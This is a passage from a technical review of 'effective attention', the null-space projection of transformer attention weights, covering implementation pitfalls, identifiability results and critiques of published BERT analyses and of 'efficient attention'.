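3. Project the row onto them: $a^{\parallel} = \sum_k (a \cdot u_k)\, u_k^\top$.
4. Subtract: $a^{\perp} = a - a^{\parallel}$.

For the three tokens above, the singular values are $\sqrt{2}$ and 1, and the corresponding columns of $U$ are $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(0, 0, 1)$. The third column, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, spans the null space. Its dot product with the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) is $0.6/\sqrt{2}$, so the null component is (0.3, −0.3, 0).

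| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Null component | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Effective attention | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | (0.8, 0.2) |

Two details of the second step can cause implementation errors. Sun and Marasović describe the null vectors as rows of $U$, but in this decomposition they are columns. Also, a matrix with more rows than columns has only $d_v$ singular values. The remaining $n - d_v$ columns of $U$ have no corresponding singular value but also belong to the null space, like the third column in the example. PyTorch's *torch.svd* omits these columns by default, so code that checks only for zero singular values will often find none and return standard attention unchanged. The newer *torch.linalg.svd* returns the full decomposition by default.

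Keeping the $r$ columns with nonzero singular values is safer than looking for the others. If $U_r$ contains the kept columns, then $a^{\perp} = a\,U_rU_r^\top$, and both kinds of decomposition give the right answer.

The value vectors should be the ones the head averages, including any bias. The published derivations leave the bias out, which is harmless for standard attention because each row sums to 1. An effective row may have a different sum, so calculating it without the bias and then using it in a model that has one can change the output.

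#### The smallest row with the same output

Effective attention is the shortest row of numbers that gives the head's output. Any row $b$ with $bV = aV$ differs from $a^{\perp}$ by some null vector $x$. Since $x$ is at right angles to $a^{\perp}$, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|b\|^2 = \|a^{\perp}\|^2 + \|x\|^2,$$

which is smallest when $x = 0$. In the example, the squared length is 0.54 for standard attention, 0.36 for effective attention and 0.18 for the null component.

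This also means that effective attention depends on the weights only through the output. An equivalent formula for a single entry is

$$a^{\perp}_j = z\,(V^\top V)^{+}\,v_j^\top,$$

where $^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists. In the example, $V^\top V$ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rescaling the output (0.8, 0.2) gives (0.4, 0.2), and the dot products with the three value vectors are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. So someone who has never seen the attention weights can calculate effective attention from the head's output and the value vectors.

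Each effective weight therefore combines several tokens' standard weights. In the example, token 1's effective weight is half of its own standard weight plus half of token 2's, or 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.4. The coefficient on a token's own standard weight is the matching diagonal entry of $U_rU_r^\top$. These entries sum to $r$, so they average $r/n$. For a head of rank 64, the average coefficient is 1/2 in a text of 128 tokens and 1/8 in a text of 512.

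#### Negative entries

Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. Suppose two tokens have one-dimensional values 1 and −1, with attention weights 0.8 and 0.2. The output is 0.6, and the shortest row that produces it is (0.3, −0.3), which sums to 0. Token 2 has a negative effective weight because its value has the opposite sign to the output. The effective weights in the three-token example sum to 1 only because the two columns of $V$ add up to a column of ones.

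Entries of effective attention can't be larger than 1, although Sun and Marasović write that they might be. The length of a row of softmax weights is at most 1, and projection never makes a row longer. An entry above 1 is a sign of a mistake in the code.

Brunner and colleagues considered using the null space of $[V, \mathbf{1}]$, which would make each row of effective attention sum to 1. They decided against it because $V$ alone determines whether a component affects the output, and because they thought the signs of the weights might be informative. Naim and Asher took this approach and called the result efficient attention. They build a basis for the columns of $[V, \mathbf{1}]$ by Gaussian elimination and project each row of attention weights onto it. This leaves the output unchanged, and each row still sums to 1.

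Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention has no negative entries, which would make it a probability distribution. The claim is false. For three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2 and weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, efficient attention is about (0.758, 0.333, −0.092). These entries sum to 1 and give the original output of 0.15, but the last is negative. Their proof goes from $n$ tokens to $n + 1$ by assuming that the first $n$ entries already form a row that meets all the conditions, which they generally don't.

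### Short texts and the threshold for zero

If a text has no more than $d_v$ tokens and their value vectors are linearly independent, the null space contains only zero and effective attention equals standard attention. Brunner and colleagues found a correlation of 1 between the two in BERT for Wikipedia passages of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation fell as passages got longer. Many newer models have a head dimension of 128, so the two must diverge once a text reaches 129 tokens, which is still short for a prompt.

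"Linearly independent" needs a numerical definition. The documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, explains that rounding generally prevents a singular value from coming out as exactly zero, even when one vector is an exact combination of others. NumPy's default is to count a singular value as zero if it is below

$$\sigma_{\max} \times \max(n, d_v) \times \varepsilon,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value and $\varepsilon$ is the spacing of floating-point numbers near 1. For 32-bit numbers $\varepsilon$ is about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, so the threshold for 128 tokens is about 0.000015 times the largest singular value. Bhardwaj and colleagues used nearly the same rule.

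The threshold should match the precision at which the model ran. If someone converts 32-bit value vectors to 64-bit before the decomposition, the default threshold becomes far smaller than the rounding errors in the data, and the code will treat those errors as real differences between tokens. The same problem occurs when the model ran in 16-bit and the decomposition runs in 32-bit. NumPy's documentation recommends a tolerance close to the uncertainty in the data when that uncertainty is larger than rounding error.

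A small change in the threshold can greatly change the effective attention weights. Suppose two tokens have the value vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) and the attention weights 0.9 and 0.1. The vectors are linearly independent, so effective attention is also (0.9, 0.1). The singular values are about 1.41 and 0.007. With a threshold of 0.01, the smaller one counts as zero, and effective attention becomes about (0.5, 0.5). The output barely changes, from (1, 0.001) to about (1, 0.005). In general, the length of the change in output can't exceed the threshold, but the change in the weights can be much larger.

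This matters if real value matrices have many small singular values. *CSKV* (2024) found that most singular values of the stored keys in one layer of LLaMA-2-7B were around zero, and that the stored values showed a similar pattern. A matrix can have full rank by NumPy's rule and still have many directions that hardly affect the output. Someone who raises the threshold to remove these directions is calculating a different, approximate measure and should report the threshold.

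A simple check is to put the effective weights back into the head and compare outputs. With a strict threshold, the outputs should match to within rounding. When Naim and Asher did this with efficient attention on four text classification datasets, the predictions differed by 0.02 to 0.03 (root mean square). They attributed this to approximation errors. But 32-bit rounding usually causes far smaller differences, so the elimination step may have amplified the errors or dropped a direction that affected the output.

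### Padding and later tokens

Comparing outputs doesn't catch every mistake. Software usually processes texts in batches and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones to make their lengths equal. A mask gives the padding zero attention weight, but each padding token still has a value vector. If the code includes these vectors in $V$, it finds a null space that the real text doesn't have.

Suppose a text has two tokens with value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and attention weights 0.7 and 0.3. These vectors are independent, so effective attention should be (0.7, 0.3). Now add a padding token with value vector (1, 0) and weight 0. If the projection includes all three vectors, effective attention becomes (0.35, 0.3, 0.35). Half of the first token's weight has moved to the padding token, but the output is still (0.7, 0.3).

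Sun and Marasović could lead readers into this error, because they define $n$ as the maximum input length and say that a null space exists when $n$ exceeds the head dimension. Instead, $n$ should be the number of real tokens. They analysed MRPC, among other datasets, with a maximum length of 128 tokens. MRPC contains sentence pairs labelled for whether they are paraphrases. According to Brunner and colleagues, the 408 pairs in its development set range from 26 to 92 tokens and average 58. A 58-token pair normally has no null space in BERT-base, but padding it to 128 tokens creates one of at least 64 dimensions.

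Removing the padding from both the weights and the value vectors before the decomposition fixes the problem. Setting the padding's value vectors to zero also works and keeps every matrix in a batch the same size. Any weight left on a padding token after the projection indicates an error.

Later tokens cause the same problem in a decoder-only model. Their weights are also zero, since the attention matrix has only zeros above its diagonal (*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, 2025), but they still have value vectors. Projecting every row with the complete value matrix therefore puts weight on tokens that the head could not have read. If the third token in the padding example were a later word instead, it would receive 0.35 of the weight of a row that ends before it.

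Row $i$ therefore needs its own projection, using only the first $i$ value vectors. The null space for row $i$ has at least $i - d_v$ dimensions when $i$ is larger than $d_v$, and usually none otherwise. With a head dimension of 64, the first 64 rows are normally unchanged, and the null component can make up a larger share of later rows. Brunner and colleagues say that their analysis extends easily to models such as GPT, which is true as long as the projection is computed separately for each row.

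### Running time

Sun and Marasović measured how long BERT-base took to process five test sets with each kind of attention. Effective attention roughly doubled the time, from 29 to 58 seconds on the smallest test set and from about 11 to 21 minutes on the largest. The extra time comes from a decomposition for each of the 144 heads, plus the projections. Sun and Marasović recommend using a subset of the data for quantitative analysis if speed is a problem.

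Those figures are for inputs of at most 128 tokens, and the choice of method matters more for longer ones. Projecting onto the null space involves $n - r$ columns, so the computation for an attention matrix grows roughly with the cube of the text's length. If the method keeps the $r$ nonzero columns instead, the computation grows with the square, as it does for attention itself. In models with grouped-query attention, heads that share value vectors can also share a decomposition.

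In a decoder-only model, the formula with $V^\top V$ avoids most of the work of computing a new decomposition for every row. This matrix is only $d_v \times d_v$, and moving from one row to the next only adds $v_i^\top v_i$ to it. However, computing $V^\top V$ squares the singular values. A singular value that was 0.0001 times the largest becomes 0.00000001 times the largest, which is below the precision of 32-bit numbers, so this calculation should use 64-bit numbers from the start.

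## Whether the removed part of the attention was unused

Brunner and colleagues describe effective attention as the part of the weights that "actually affects the model output." Removing the null component leaves the head's output unchanged, but only for the head's current value vectors. Changing a single value vector is enough to make the outputs with and without the null component differ.

### Setting one value vector to zero

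The three-token row from the previous section has weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and value vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its output is (0.8, 0.2). The table shows how far the output moves if we keep the weights and replace one value vector with zeros.

| Value vector set to zero | New output | Change in output | Standard attention | Effective attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
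| Token 2 | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Token 3 | (0.8, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Because every value vector here has length 1, removing what a token supplies moves the output by a distance equal to that token's standard attention weight. Effective attention gives tokens 1 and 2 the same score, although removing what token 1 supplies moves the output seven times as far as removing what token 2 supplies.

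A shared bank account has the same property. If one person pays in £70 and another £10, nobody can tell from the £80 balance who paid what, and £40 each is a reasonable guess. But if the first person had paid nothing, the balance would be £10.

Cunningham and Cirone used this intervention to remove tokens from four open language models, including LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They set projected value vectors to zero in each layer and let the changes carry through to later layers. Deleting a token outright would widen the gap in the example, because the softmax would redistribute its weight among the other tokens. The output would move by 0.66 without token 1 and by 0.03 without token 2.

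In general, if someone adds a matrix of changes $D$ to the value matrix and holds the weights fixed, the output changes by

$$aD = a^{\perp}D + a^{\parallel}D.$$

Effective attention predicts only the first term, so its error is the null component times the change. The error is zero if $D = VM$ for some matrix $M$, meaning that the same linear map changes every value vector. Deleting one of a head's 64 value dimensions and editing the output projection are both changes of this kind. A change to one token's value vector usually is not, if the null space contains nonzero vectors.

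Recalculating effective attention after the change doesn't solve the problem. With token 1's value vector at zero, the effective weights become (0, 0.1, 0.2). Token 2's effective weight drops from 0.4 to 0.1, although its attention weight and value vector haven't changed, because its earlier effective weight included part of token 1's attention weight.

### What the null component contains

The projection is a linear regression with no intercept. It predicts each weight in a row from the entries of the value vector of the token it applies to, using the same coefficients for all the tokens. The fitted values are effective attention, and the residuals are the null component.

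The null component is the part of the head's attention weights that no linear function of the tokens' value vectors can predict. Some heads attend partly by position, for example to the previous token or to the nearer of two copies of a name. If the value vectors contain little information about position, much of this positional pattern will end up in the null component. Someone who wants to know where the head attends would presumably want to keep that component.

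The null component is the part of the attention weights that cancels out when multiplied by a particular value matrix. It includes real differences in how much the head read from each token, so it isn't unused in the ordinary sense.

### What the output reveals about the weights

Effective attention is more defensible as a description of what someone could recover from the output. In the duplicate-value example, it preserves the 0.2 on token 3 and the total of 0.8 on the other two, which is all that an observer could work out exactly. Splitting the 0.8 equally doesn't imply any knowledge of how it was originally divided between those two tokens.

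But the observer also knows that softmax weights are positive and sum to 1, which the projection ignores. Suppose three tokens have the values −1, 0 and 1 and the weights 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96. The output is 0.94, and effective attention is (−0.47, 0, 0.47). The output equals token 3's weight minus token 1's, so the observer can work out that token 3's weight is at least 0.94 and, because the weights sum to 1, at most 0.97. Effective attention gives token 3 only 0.47, about half its actual weight.

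A range for each weight would be more informative. Here the ranges are 0 to 0.03, 0 to 0.06, and 0.94 to 0.97. In the duplicate-value example, they are 0 to 0.8 for each of the first two tokens and exactly 0.2 for the third. Finding the ends of a range requires solving two linear programs (a standard type of optimization problem) per token, which is slower than a projection but shows how uncertain each weight is.

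#### Observers who can vary the input

All of this concerns one output from one input. An observer who can change the input may learn far more. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) proves this for a simplified model, a stack of attention layers with one head each and no masks, residual paths or feed-forward layers. Except at special parameter values, the model's complete input-output function determines the matrix that each layer uses to turn a pair of tokens into a score. Anyone who has those matrices can calculate all the attention weights for any input, including the null components that a single output does not reveal.

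*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) has a related result for several heads. The "queries" are inputs that an observer submits to the model. Heads that compute scores with the same matrix always have the same attention weights, so an observer can recover only their combined values. Heads with different matrices can't cancel each other out on every input, even if the observer sees only a single output number at the last token.

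These proofs don't make recovery practical. In one of Konda's tests of a two-layer model, every parameter was known except one in the last layer. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00000016 to the output made the typical error in that parameter larger than the parameter itself. The results also don't cover complete transformers, and Konda leaves residual paths and multiple heads to future work.

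Konda's exceptions include a case where attention has no effect. If all the scores in one layer are zero, the layer gives every token the same average, so its output vectors are all identical. Every later layer then averages identical vectors, so its attention weights make no difference for any input. Only an intervention inside the model, such as setting one value vector to zero, could reveal those weights.

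### Whether the head could have produced the alternatives

Bhardwaj and colleagues dispute how much information about the attention weights is missing from the output. If the limited length of a head's queries and keys prevents it from producing most of the other weights that would give the same output, the output reveals more about the weights than Brunner and colleagues thought.

Their evidence is the IMDB test from the previous section, in which every alternative needed a score matrix of rank above 64, more than the head could produce. To build an alternative, they combined null vectors of $[V, \mathbf{1}]$ with random coefficients between −10 and 10, scaled each row to keep the weights from going negative, and took logarithms to get the scores. Adding a constant to a whole row of scores doesn't change the softmax output, so they chose these constants to lower the rank. This can lower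 it by only one, so a typical alternative for a 66-token review still needs a rank of 65.

Random sampling would miss low-rank alternatives even where they certainly exist. Bhardwaj and colleagues also treat the scores before the softmax as if they were the weights, and prove that alternatives within the rank limit then always exist when the text is longer than the head dimension. The proof changes the first 64 rows by null vectors and then builds every other row from those 64 by the same formula as before. Changing each row at random would almost always exceed the rank limit, so the same test would have wrongly suggested uniqueness here.

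#### Alternatives within the rank limit

With the softmax included, we can still find different weights that give the same output by changing the keys and queries rather than the weights directly. Suppose a head has keys and values of length one. The values of three tokens are −1, 0 and 1, their keys are also −1, 0 and 1, and the query is 0.69. The weights are (0.143, 0.286, 0.571) and the output is 0.43. If we change the first key to 0 and the query to 1.18, the weights become (0.190, 0.190, 0.619), but the output is still 0.43. In both cases, the scores are the keys multiplied by a single query number, so they are within the rank limit.

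The same method works for larger heads. When queries and value vectors both have 64 entries, each receiving token has 64 adjustable numbers in its query and 64 numbers in its output to restore. After a small change to the keys, a small change to each query can usually restore all the outputs. Some key changes leave the weights as they were, because the softmax ignores a vector added to every key and the queries can undo a linear recoding of the keys. Setting those aside, the remaining freedom has

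$$64n - 64 - 64^2 = 64(n - 65)$$

dimensions. This is above zero from 66 tokens onward, which is also where Brunner and colleagues' proof starts to apply. At 128 tokens it is 4,032. The rank limit rules out most alternatives drawn at random, but a continuous family of others usually remains.

The previous section's count gave the opposite result because it took the keys as known. With the actual keys fixed, only the queries can vary, and the solutions are usually isolated. So the objection holds for an observer who knows the keys. However, someone with access to a head's keys and values will normally have its attention weights too, so they don't need to recover them.

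An exact rank test is also strict, since a head may be able to approximate a pattern that it can't produce exactly. Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller proved in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (2021) that one fixed attention module can approximate any sparse pattern to a chosen precision if its inputs are suitable. The hidden size it needs grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Their proof covers patterns with a bounded number of nonzero entries in each row and column, so it doesn't apply directly to the IMDB alternatives.

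#### The identifiable variants

Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend smaller keys, and counting unknowns supports this. Each token's query and key together contain $2d_k$ unknowns, and its output gives $d_v$ equations. If the keys are at most half as long as the value vectors, the unknowns don't outnumber the equations at any text length. For value vectors with 64 entries, that means keys with at most 32.

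Their other variant lengthens the value vectors to 512 entries and sums the heads' outputs. They trained one-layer encoders of both designs with nine key sizes on ten text classification datasets. The table gives test accuracy for four of them. SST contains film review sentences with three possible labels, SNLI contains sentence pairs, and Yahoo contains questions sorted by topic.

| Dataset | Usual values, key size 1 | 32 | 64 | Long values, key size 1 | 32 | 64 |
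|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.884 | 0.824 | 0.803 | 0.888 | 0.882 | 0.877 |
| SST | 0.643 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.599 | 0.629 | 0.592 |
| SNLI | 0.675 | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.683 | 0.669 | 0.663 |
| Yahoo | 0.695 | 0.627 | 0.616 | 0.697 | 0.694 | 0.688 |

Neither change seems to reduce accuracy. At a key size of 64, the long-value design did better on all ten datasets. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that its extra parameters are one reason.

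It is less clear that this would hold for harder tasks. Keys of length one were often the best setting, even though a query can only favour high or low values when each key is a single number. This suggests that these tasks need little selective attention. Even the sentence-pair task was a weak test of attention, because the encoder processed each sentence separately and no token could attend to the other sentence. Bhardwaj and colleagues speculate that more complex tasks may need longer keys. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) argue in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* that small heads limit what attention can express, and propose making the head size equal to the input length.

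A design without a null space makes it unnecessary to choose between the two measures. This helps when designing a new model, but not when interpreting an existing one.

### Efficient attention

In terms of the regression, the column of ones that Naim and Asher add to the value matrix is an intercept. It makes the efficient weights sum to 1 and keeps them the same when we add one vector to every value vector. Because attention weights sum to 1, this addition shifts the output by that vector whatever the weights are, so the shift contains no information about them. Effective attention changes anyway. In the example with values −1, 0 and 1, it was (−0.47, 0, 0.47). Adding 1 to each value changes it to (0, 0.39, 0.78), although the head distributed its weight exactly as before. Efficient attention is about (−0.137, 0.333, 0.803) both times. It therefore doesn't depend on whether the code includes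 a bias in the value vectors.

On the duplicate-value row, however, efficient attention is again (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), so it does no better than effective attention when we set a value vector to zero. Naim and Asher argue that replacing the standard weights with efficient ones gives a strongly equivalent model, because every later state stays the same. That is true for an unaltered input, but if we store the efficient weights and then set token 1's value vector to zero, the output moves by 0.4, compared with 0.7 in the original model.

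Efficient attention is also biased toward equal weights, because each of its rows is the closest to uniform of all the rows that sum to 1 and give the original output. Naim and Asher found that their efficient weights were fairly uniform and suggested that this was a reason equal weights had worked so well in the experiments of 2019. But the projection would make the weights more uniform in any model with a null space, so their uniformity is little evidence of what the classifier required.

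#### Experiments on four datasets

Naim and Asher ran three experiments on IMDB, AG News (news articles), SST and 20 Newsgroups (hockey and baseball posts). They used Wiegreffe and Pinter's architecture, which has one attention layer between an encoder and a decoder. Their algebra also applies to transformers, but they tested none, so the experiments are not evidence about trained transformer heads.

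The first was the comparison of predictions described in the previous section. The differences they attributed to approximation were as large on SST as on any other dataset. SST consists of single sentences, most of which are probably too short to have a null space. If so, the projection should have changed nothing, which again suggests a numerical problem in the calculation.

The second experiment compared the original weights with the adversarial weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. Naim and Asher expected both to have the same efficient attention and called the differences negligible. The average Wasserstein distance (how far one distribution must move to match the other) was between 0.005 and 0.029. But an IMDB review averages 179 tokens, so the average weight is about 0.006, and differences between weights will tend to look small in absolute terms.

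Naim and Asher also report a relative measure, the length of the difference between the two sets of weights divided by the sum of their lengths. It is 0 for identical weights and can't exceed 1. It was 0.33 on IMDB, 0.15 on AG News, 0.29 on SST and 0.70 on 20 Newsgroups. They consider this measure less robust, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the two sets being the same up to rounding. There was also no strong reason to expect them to be the same. The decoder turns a whole vector into one prediction, so two quite different vectors can lead to the same prediction, whereas effective attention removes only differences that leave the attention layer's output unchanged.

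For the third experiment they replaced each weight $\alpha$ with $1 - \alpha$. Both the efficient weights and the predictions changed, which they took as evidence that different efficient weights cause different predictions. However, each row of new weights sums to $n - 1$ instead of 1, so for a 179-token review the decoder receives a vector on the scale of 178 times an average. They don't mention rescaling the rows. A change in predictions after such a distortion doesn't show much about which weights mattered. The average distance of 0.98 between the two sets of efficient weights on IMDB is also about what one would expect from comparing numbers near 0 with numbers near 1.

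#### Negative weights

Naim and Asher's main argument for efficient attention over effective attention is that its rows are probability distributions. The previous section gave one counterexample, and the example with values −1, 0 and 1 is another that shows where the negative entries come from. The weights there were (0.02, 0.02, 0.96), and the null space of $[V, \mathbf{1}]$ consists of the multiples of (1, −2, 1). Subtracting the projection onto it gives

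$$(0.02,\ 0.02,\ 0.96) - \frac{0.94}{6}\,(1,\ -2,\ 1) \approx (-0.137,\ 0.333,\ 0.803).$$

The first entry is negative because the regression fits the weights with a straight line, $0.333 + 0.47v$, and a line steep enough to follow one very large weight falls below zero at the other end. The third entry is too small, since the output alone implies that token 3's weight is at least 0.94.

Effective attention is likely to have many negative entries in long texts. If a head of dimension 64 puts nearly all its weight on one token out of 128, that token's effective weight will typically be about 0.51. The other 127 entries then average about 0.004, but their root-mean-square size is about 0.044, because the squares of the whole row must also sum to 0.51. Unless the value vectors have some special structure, nearly half of those 127 entries will probably be negative.

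Naim and Asher don't appear to have published a correction. HAL, a French open archive, lists only a first version of their conference paper, from December 2024, and its abstract still describes efficient attention matrices as probability distributions.

One can get a genuine probability distribution by choosing the row closest to equal weights among all rows that have no negative entries, sum to 1 and give the original output. Such a row always exists because standard attention meets these conditions. In the example above, it is (0, 0.06, 0.94), which is much closer to the real weights than either projection is. Finding it takes a small optimization for each row instead of a matrix multiplication, and this method would still give the two duplicate tokens 0.4 each. Brunner and colleagues mentioned a version restricted to valid weights but left other formulations to future research.

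## What effective attention changes in readings of BERT

Two groups have directly compared standard and effective attention in a trained transformer, both using BERT-base. Brunner and colleagues included a small comparison in the 2020 conference paper that introduced effective attention, and Sun and Marasović published a larger one in August 2021. Both found that effective attention removes much of the weight on separator tokens and makes ordinary words stand out more. It is less clear that effective attention gives a better reading of BERT, partly because many of the texts in the larger comparison were probably too short for the two measures to differ.

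### Wikipedia passages

Brunner and colleagues ran BERT, without fine-tuning it, on the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used, with a maximum of 128 tokens. As mentioned earlier, the correlation between standard and effective weights fell below 1 once texts passed 64 tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues repeated this comparison and also found the two sets of weights identical on short inputs.

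Much of the fall in correlation between effective and standard attention on longer texts follows from the number of dimensions in the value vectors, which is 64 per head. If a few tokens dominate a row and the value vectors point in random directions, the correlation for a text of $n$ tokens should be roughly $\sqrt{64/n}$, or 0.71 at 128 tokens and 0.35 at 512. So the result confirms that the choice of measure matters for long texts, but it isn't evidence that either measure is better.

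Clark and colleagues averaged standard attention by token type and found that [CLS] receives the most in BERT's early layers, [SEP] in the middle layers, and periods and commas in the last layers. With effective attention, the [SEP] peak in the middle layers disappeared, as did a sharp peak for punctuation between layers 10 and 12. Periods and commas generally received more effective attention than [CLS] or [SEP] did.

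Brunner and colleagues concluded that the [SEP] peak is irrelevant to the output in those layers. This agrees with Clark and colleagues, who had suggested from an analysis of gradients that attending to [SEP] is usually a "no-op", a way for a head to do almost nothing. But the projection alone can't establish this. Suppose a head puts nearly all its weight on [SEP], whose value vector is short:

| Token | Standard attention | Value vector | Weighted vector | Effective attention |
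|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.05 | (1, 0) | (0.05, 0) | 0.137 |
| Word 2 | 0.05 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.05) | 0.137 |
| [SEP] | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.09, 0.09) | 0.027 |

The output is (0.14, 0.14). The effective weights have no peak at [SEP], even though [SEP] supplied almost two thirds of the output. Because the [SEP] vector is short, it needs a large weight to change the output even slightly. The projection finds the shortest row of weights that gives the same output, so it replaces most of the weight on [SEP] with small increases on the two words.

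If the peak at [SEP] disappears in effective attention, that is reasonable evidence that the [SEP] value vectors are short compared with the others, which norm-based measures test directly. It doesn't show that [SEP] added nothing to the output. The example also shows that a word's effective weight can be nearly three times its standard weight, even when the head gave that word very little attention.

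#### The "military brats" passage

Brunner and colleagues also plotted the attention weights of one head in the fourth layer for a passage about "military brats", the children of people in the armed forces. The standard weights fell mostly on [CLS], [SEP] and near the diagonal, where tokens attend to their neighbours. The effective weights were more even, and the weight on [CLS] and [SEP] was entirely in the null component.

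The largest off-diagonal effective weight linked "make", in "the mobility of teenagers might make them less likely to attract attention", to another "them" 48 positions away in the first sentence. Both uses of "them" refer to the military brats, so the link looks like something BERT might have learned about the passage. Brunner and colleagues suggested that the null component can hide such interactions, but warned that "one should not extrapolate too much from a single observation".

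A duller explanation is that the projection moved weight to the distant "them" from a nearby one. This head tended to attend to nearby tokens, and the token right after "make" is also "them". If the two occurrences have similar value vectors, the projection will share the nearby one's weight with the distant one, just as it split the weight between duplicate tokens in the earlier examples. The head need not have attended much to the distant pronoun. The standard weight on that pronoun would help to decide between these explanations.

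### Five GLUE tasks

Sun and Marasović wanted to find out whether these observations held more widely. They used five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests:

- RTE: whether one sentence follows from another
- MRPC: whether two sentences are paraphrases
- QNLI: whether a sentence contains the answer to a question
- SST-2: whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative
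- STS-B: how similar two sentences are in meaning

For each task, they trained BERT-base in the usual way, with a maximum length of 128 tokens, and substituted effective attention only at test time.

Their method came from *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which sorted BERT's attention maps (plots of a head's whole attention matrix) into five classes. A vertical map has stripes because most tokens attend to the same one or two tokens, almost always [CLS] or [SEP]. In a diagonal map, tokens attend to the previous or next token. A third class combines the vertical and diagonal patterns. A block map shows attention within each sentence of a two-sentence input. Maps that fit none of these four classes are called heterogeneous.

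Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained a convolutional image classifier to recognize the classes. Sun and Marasović applied this classifier to 1,000 randomly chosen maps. The table gives the percentage of maps in each class, with standard attention before the arrow and effective attention after it.

| Task | Vertical | Vertical + diagonal | Diagonal | Block | Heterogeneous |
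|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 27.9 → 11.5 | 15.2 → 2.8 | 7.4 → 12.8 | 4.5 → 32.6 | 45.1 → 40.3 |
| MRPC | 31.8 → 13.0 | 14.9 → 3.6 | 10.2 → 17.4 | 3.4 → 25.5 | 39.8 → 40.4 |
| QNLI | 27.9 → 5.1 | 15.2 → 3.4 | 7.4 → 15.8 | 4.7 → 29.3 | 45.1 → 46.4 |
| SST-2 | 17.6 → 14.6 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 6.1 → 11.5 | 38.5 → 33.8 | 37.8 → 39.4 |
| STS-B | 35.5 → 13.6 | 1.8 → 0.6 | 8.2 → 10.3 | 4.0 → 36.0 | 50.4 → 39.4 |

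On the four tasks with two texts per input, vertical maps became much rarer and block maps much more common. Sun and Marasović took this to support the view that effective attention disregards the separators, and argued that it is better for finding the linguistic features BERT uses in a task.

The table supports the claim about separators better than the claim about linguistic features. Kovaleva and colleagues thought heterogeneous maps were the most likely to contain interpretable linguistic features, but the share of these maps changed by less than 5 points on four tasks and fell by 11 points on STS-B. Diagonal maps, which show attention to neighbouring tokens, became more common on all five tasks, but they attributed this pattern to BERT's general pretraining, not to the task. The case for linguistic features therefore depends mostly on the block maps, which they thought might contain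 such features.

#### Weights from [CLS] in the last layer

Sun and Marasović also compared the weights in the last layer's [CLS] row, whose output the task's classifier uses. With standard attention, [SEP] was one of the two highest-weighted token types on every task except QNLI. With effective attention, it remained so only on SST-2. Punctuation marks also lost weight, while nouns, pronouns and verbs gained weight.

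Some of this gain may arise because they followed Kovaleva and colleagues in using only the largest weight when a text had several tokens of one type. A text may have 15 nouns but has at most two [SEP] tokens, and effective attention scatters small positive and negative weights over many tokens. In the previous section's example, where a 128-token text had nearly all the weight on one token, the other effective weights had a root-mean-square size of about 0.044. The largest of 15 such weights would typically be about 0.08, even if the head gave those 15 tokens almost no standard attention.

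Reporting only the largest weight could also lower the figure for [SEP]. If the two [SEP] tokens in a sentence pair have identical value vectors, and the other value vectors are unrelated, standard weights of 0.7 and 0.1 become effective weights of about 0.4 each. The reported maximum drops from 0.7 to about 0.4, even though the total is unchanged. SST-2 inputs have only one [SEP], which might be why [SEP] still ranked highest there.

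#### The disagreement over [CLS]

Sun and Marasović found that the weight on [CLS] hardly changed under effective attention. They first saw this in the last layer's [CLS] row. Since a token's attention to itself might be a special case, they also checked the weights that other tokens gave to [CLS] across all layers and heads, and again saw no difference from standard attention. By contrast, Brunner and colleagues had found that the weights on both [CLS] and [SEP] vanished, at least in the "military brats" example.

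BERT's pretraining includes next-sentence prediction, a task for which the last layer needs only the [CLS] vector, as Brunner and colleagues note. So Sun and Marasović are not quite right to suggest that [SEP] is associated with pretraining and [CLS] only with the later training on a task.

A more likely reason is that the two groups studied different models and texts. Brunner and colleagues used pretrained BERT on Wikipedia, while Sun and Marasović trained it further on each GLUE task, which may well change what [CLS] contributes. Kobayashi and colleagues, whose norm-based measure gave [CLS] a small contribution, also analysed Wikipedia text. Computing effective attention on the same long texts before and after training on a task could test this explanation.

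The colour scales are another possible reason. In the plots that cover all layers, Sun and Marasović scaled the effective weights to their own minimum and maximum for each task, rather than to the range from 0 to 1. Two cells of the same colour can therefore represent different weights, so a reading of "no difference" from these plots is only approximate.

#### The fine-tuning check

Kovaleva and colleagues measured how much training BERT on a task changed each head's attention, using the cosine similarity between the attention matrices before and after. The last two layers changed the most on every task but one. Sun and Marasović left that task out, repeated the measurement on the others with effective attention, and got the same result.

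They called it a soundness check and presented it as further evidence that effective attention captures the features relevant to a task. But standard attention passes the same check, so the result gives no reason to prefer either measure. They expected the two to agree because they thought changes in standard attention should come from changes in its effective part. Training also changes the value vectors, though, and with them the null space, so the null component can change as well.

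### Problems with the pattern counts

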